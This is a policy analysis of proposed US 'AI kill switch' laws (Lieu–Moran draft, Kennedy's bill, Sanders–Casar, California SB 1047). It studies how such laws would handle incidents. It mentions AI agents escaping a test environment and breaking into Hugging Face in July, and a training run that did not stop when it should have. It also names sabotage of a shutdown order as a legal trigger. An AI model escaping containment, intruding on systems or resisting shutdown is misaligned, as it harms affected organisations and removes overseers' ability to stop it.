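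The emergency powers have another gap. Officials could act on sabotage of a shutdown order, for example, or on unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people, but only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or having it attack something, to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the July break-in, which began during a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the bill would cover the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial model. The draft also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that agents have escaped from is no longer controlled. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company's lawyers could argue that the exemption still applies.

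The reporting deadline is also a problem, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so under that rule it could have waited until 4 August to tell the government. The power to order a shutdown would be most useful if a company knew about a continuing danger but refused to act, and officials had heard about the danger from someone else.

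The draft AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the break-in. It therefore seems unfair to call the bill a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, a serious concern reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes better objections in the same article. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately in an emergency, and that companies may settle for meeting the official standard instead of competing to be safer.

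Thierer is probably right about speed, but companies would have to keep a working switch whether or not officials ordered them to use it. His worry about a low standard is harder to assess. In September one of the leading laboratories, which had good reason to be careful after July, found that a run didn't stop when it should have. A modest legal minimum with regular drills might have improved on that, though the draft doesn't expressly require drills.

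US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which he said would require a kill switch from anyone "going to sell an advanced AI model" in the United States, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). By that description, the bill wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

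Kennedy would leave the switch entirely to the companies. They can act faster than a government department and know better what else will fail when a system goes down. But they also lose revenue when they shut a system down, and in the earlier example about false alarms, a company's interest in stopping was much weaker than the public's. Lieu and Moran's arrangement, in which the company operates the switch and the government can order its use, handles this conflict better, though it gives officials a power they might abuse. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told Politico that a kill switch was "not enough" and that companies should concentrate on continuous automated monitoring. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time if it had known of the problem, which suggests Gates was right that monitoring needed more work.

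A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the government had put guidelines in place (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because it restricts development, it would reach a laboratory's unreleased models. As of mid-September, none of these proposals had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). The same article quotes Senator Mark Warner's explanation that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". On 2 December, Sanders was still urging the Senate to act.

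California came closest to requiring a shutdown switch for research. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers, before training one of the largest models, to have the ability to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone had deployed them in a high-risk setting. Regulating by deployment is reasonable for a tool that does only what its users ask, but it would not cover the research model that broke into Hugging Face, which was in a test environment and had not been deployed. The law that California adopted in 2025 covers risks from internal use but does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.
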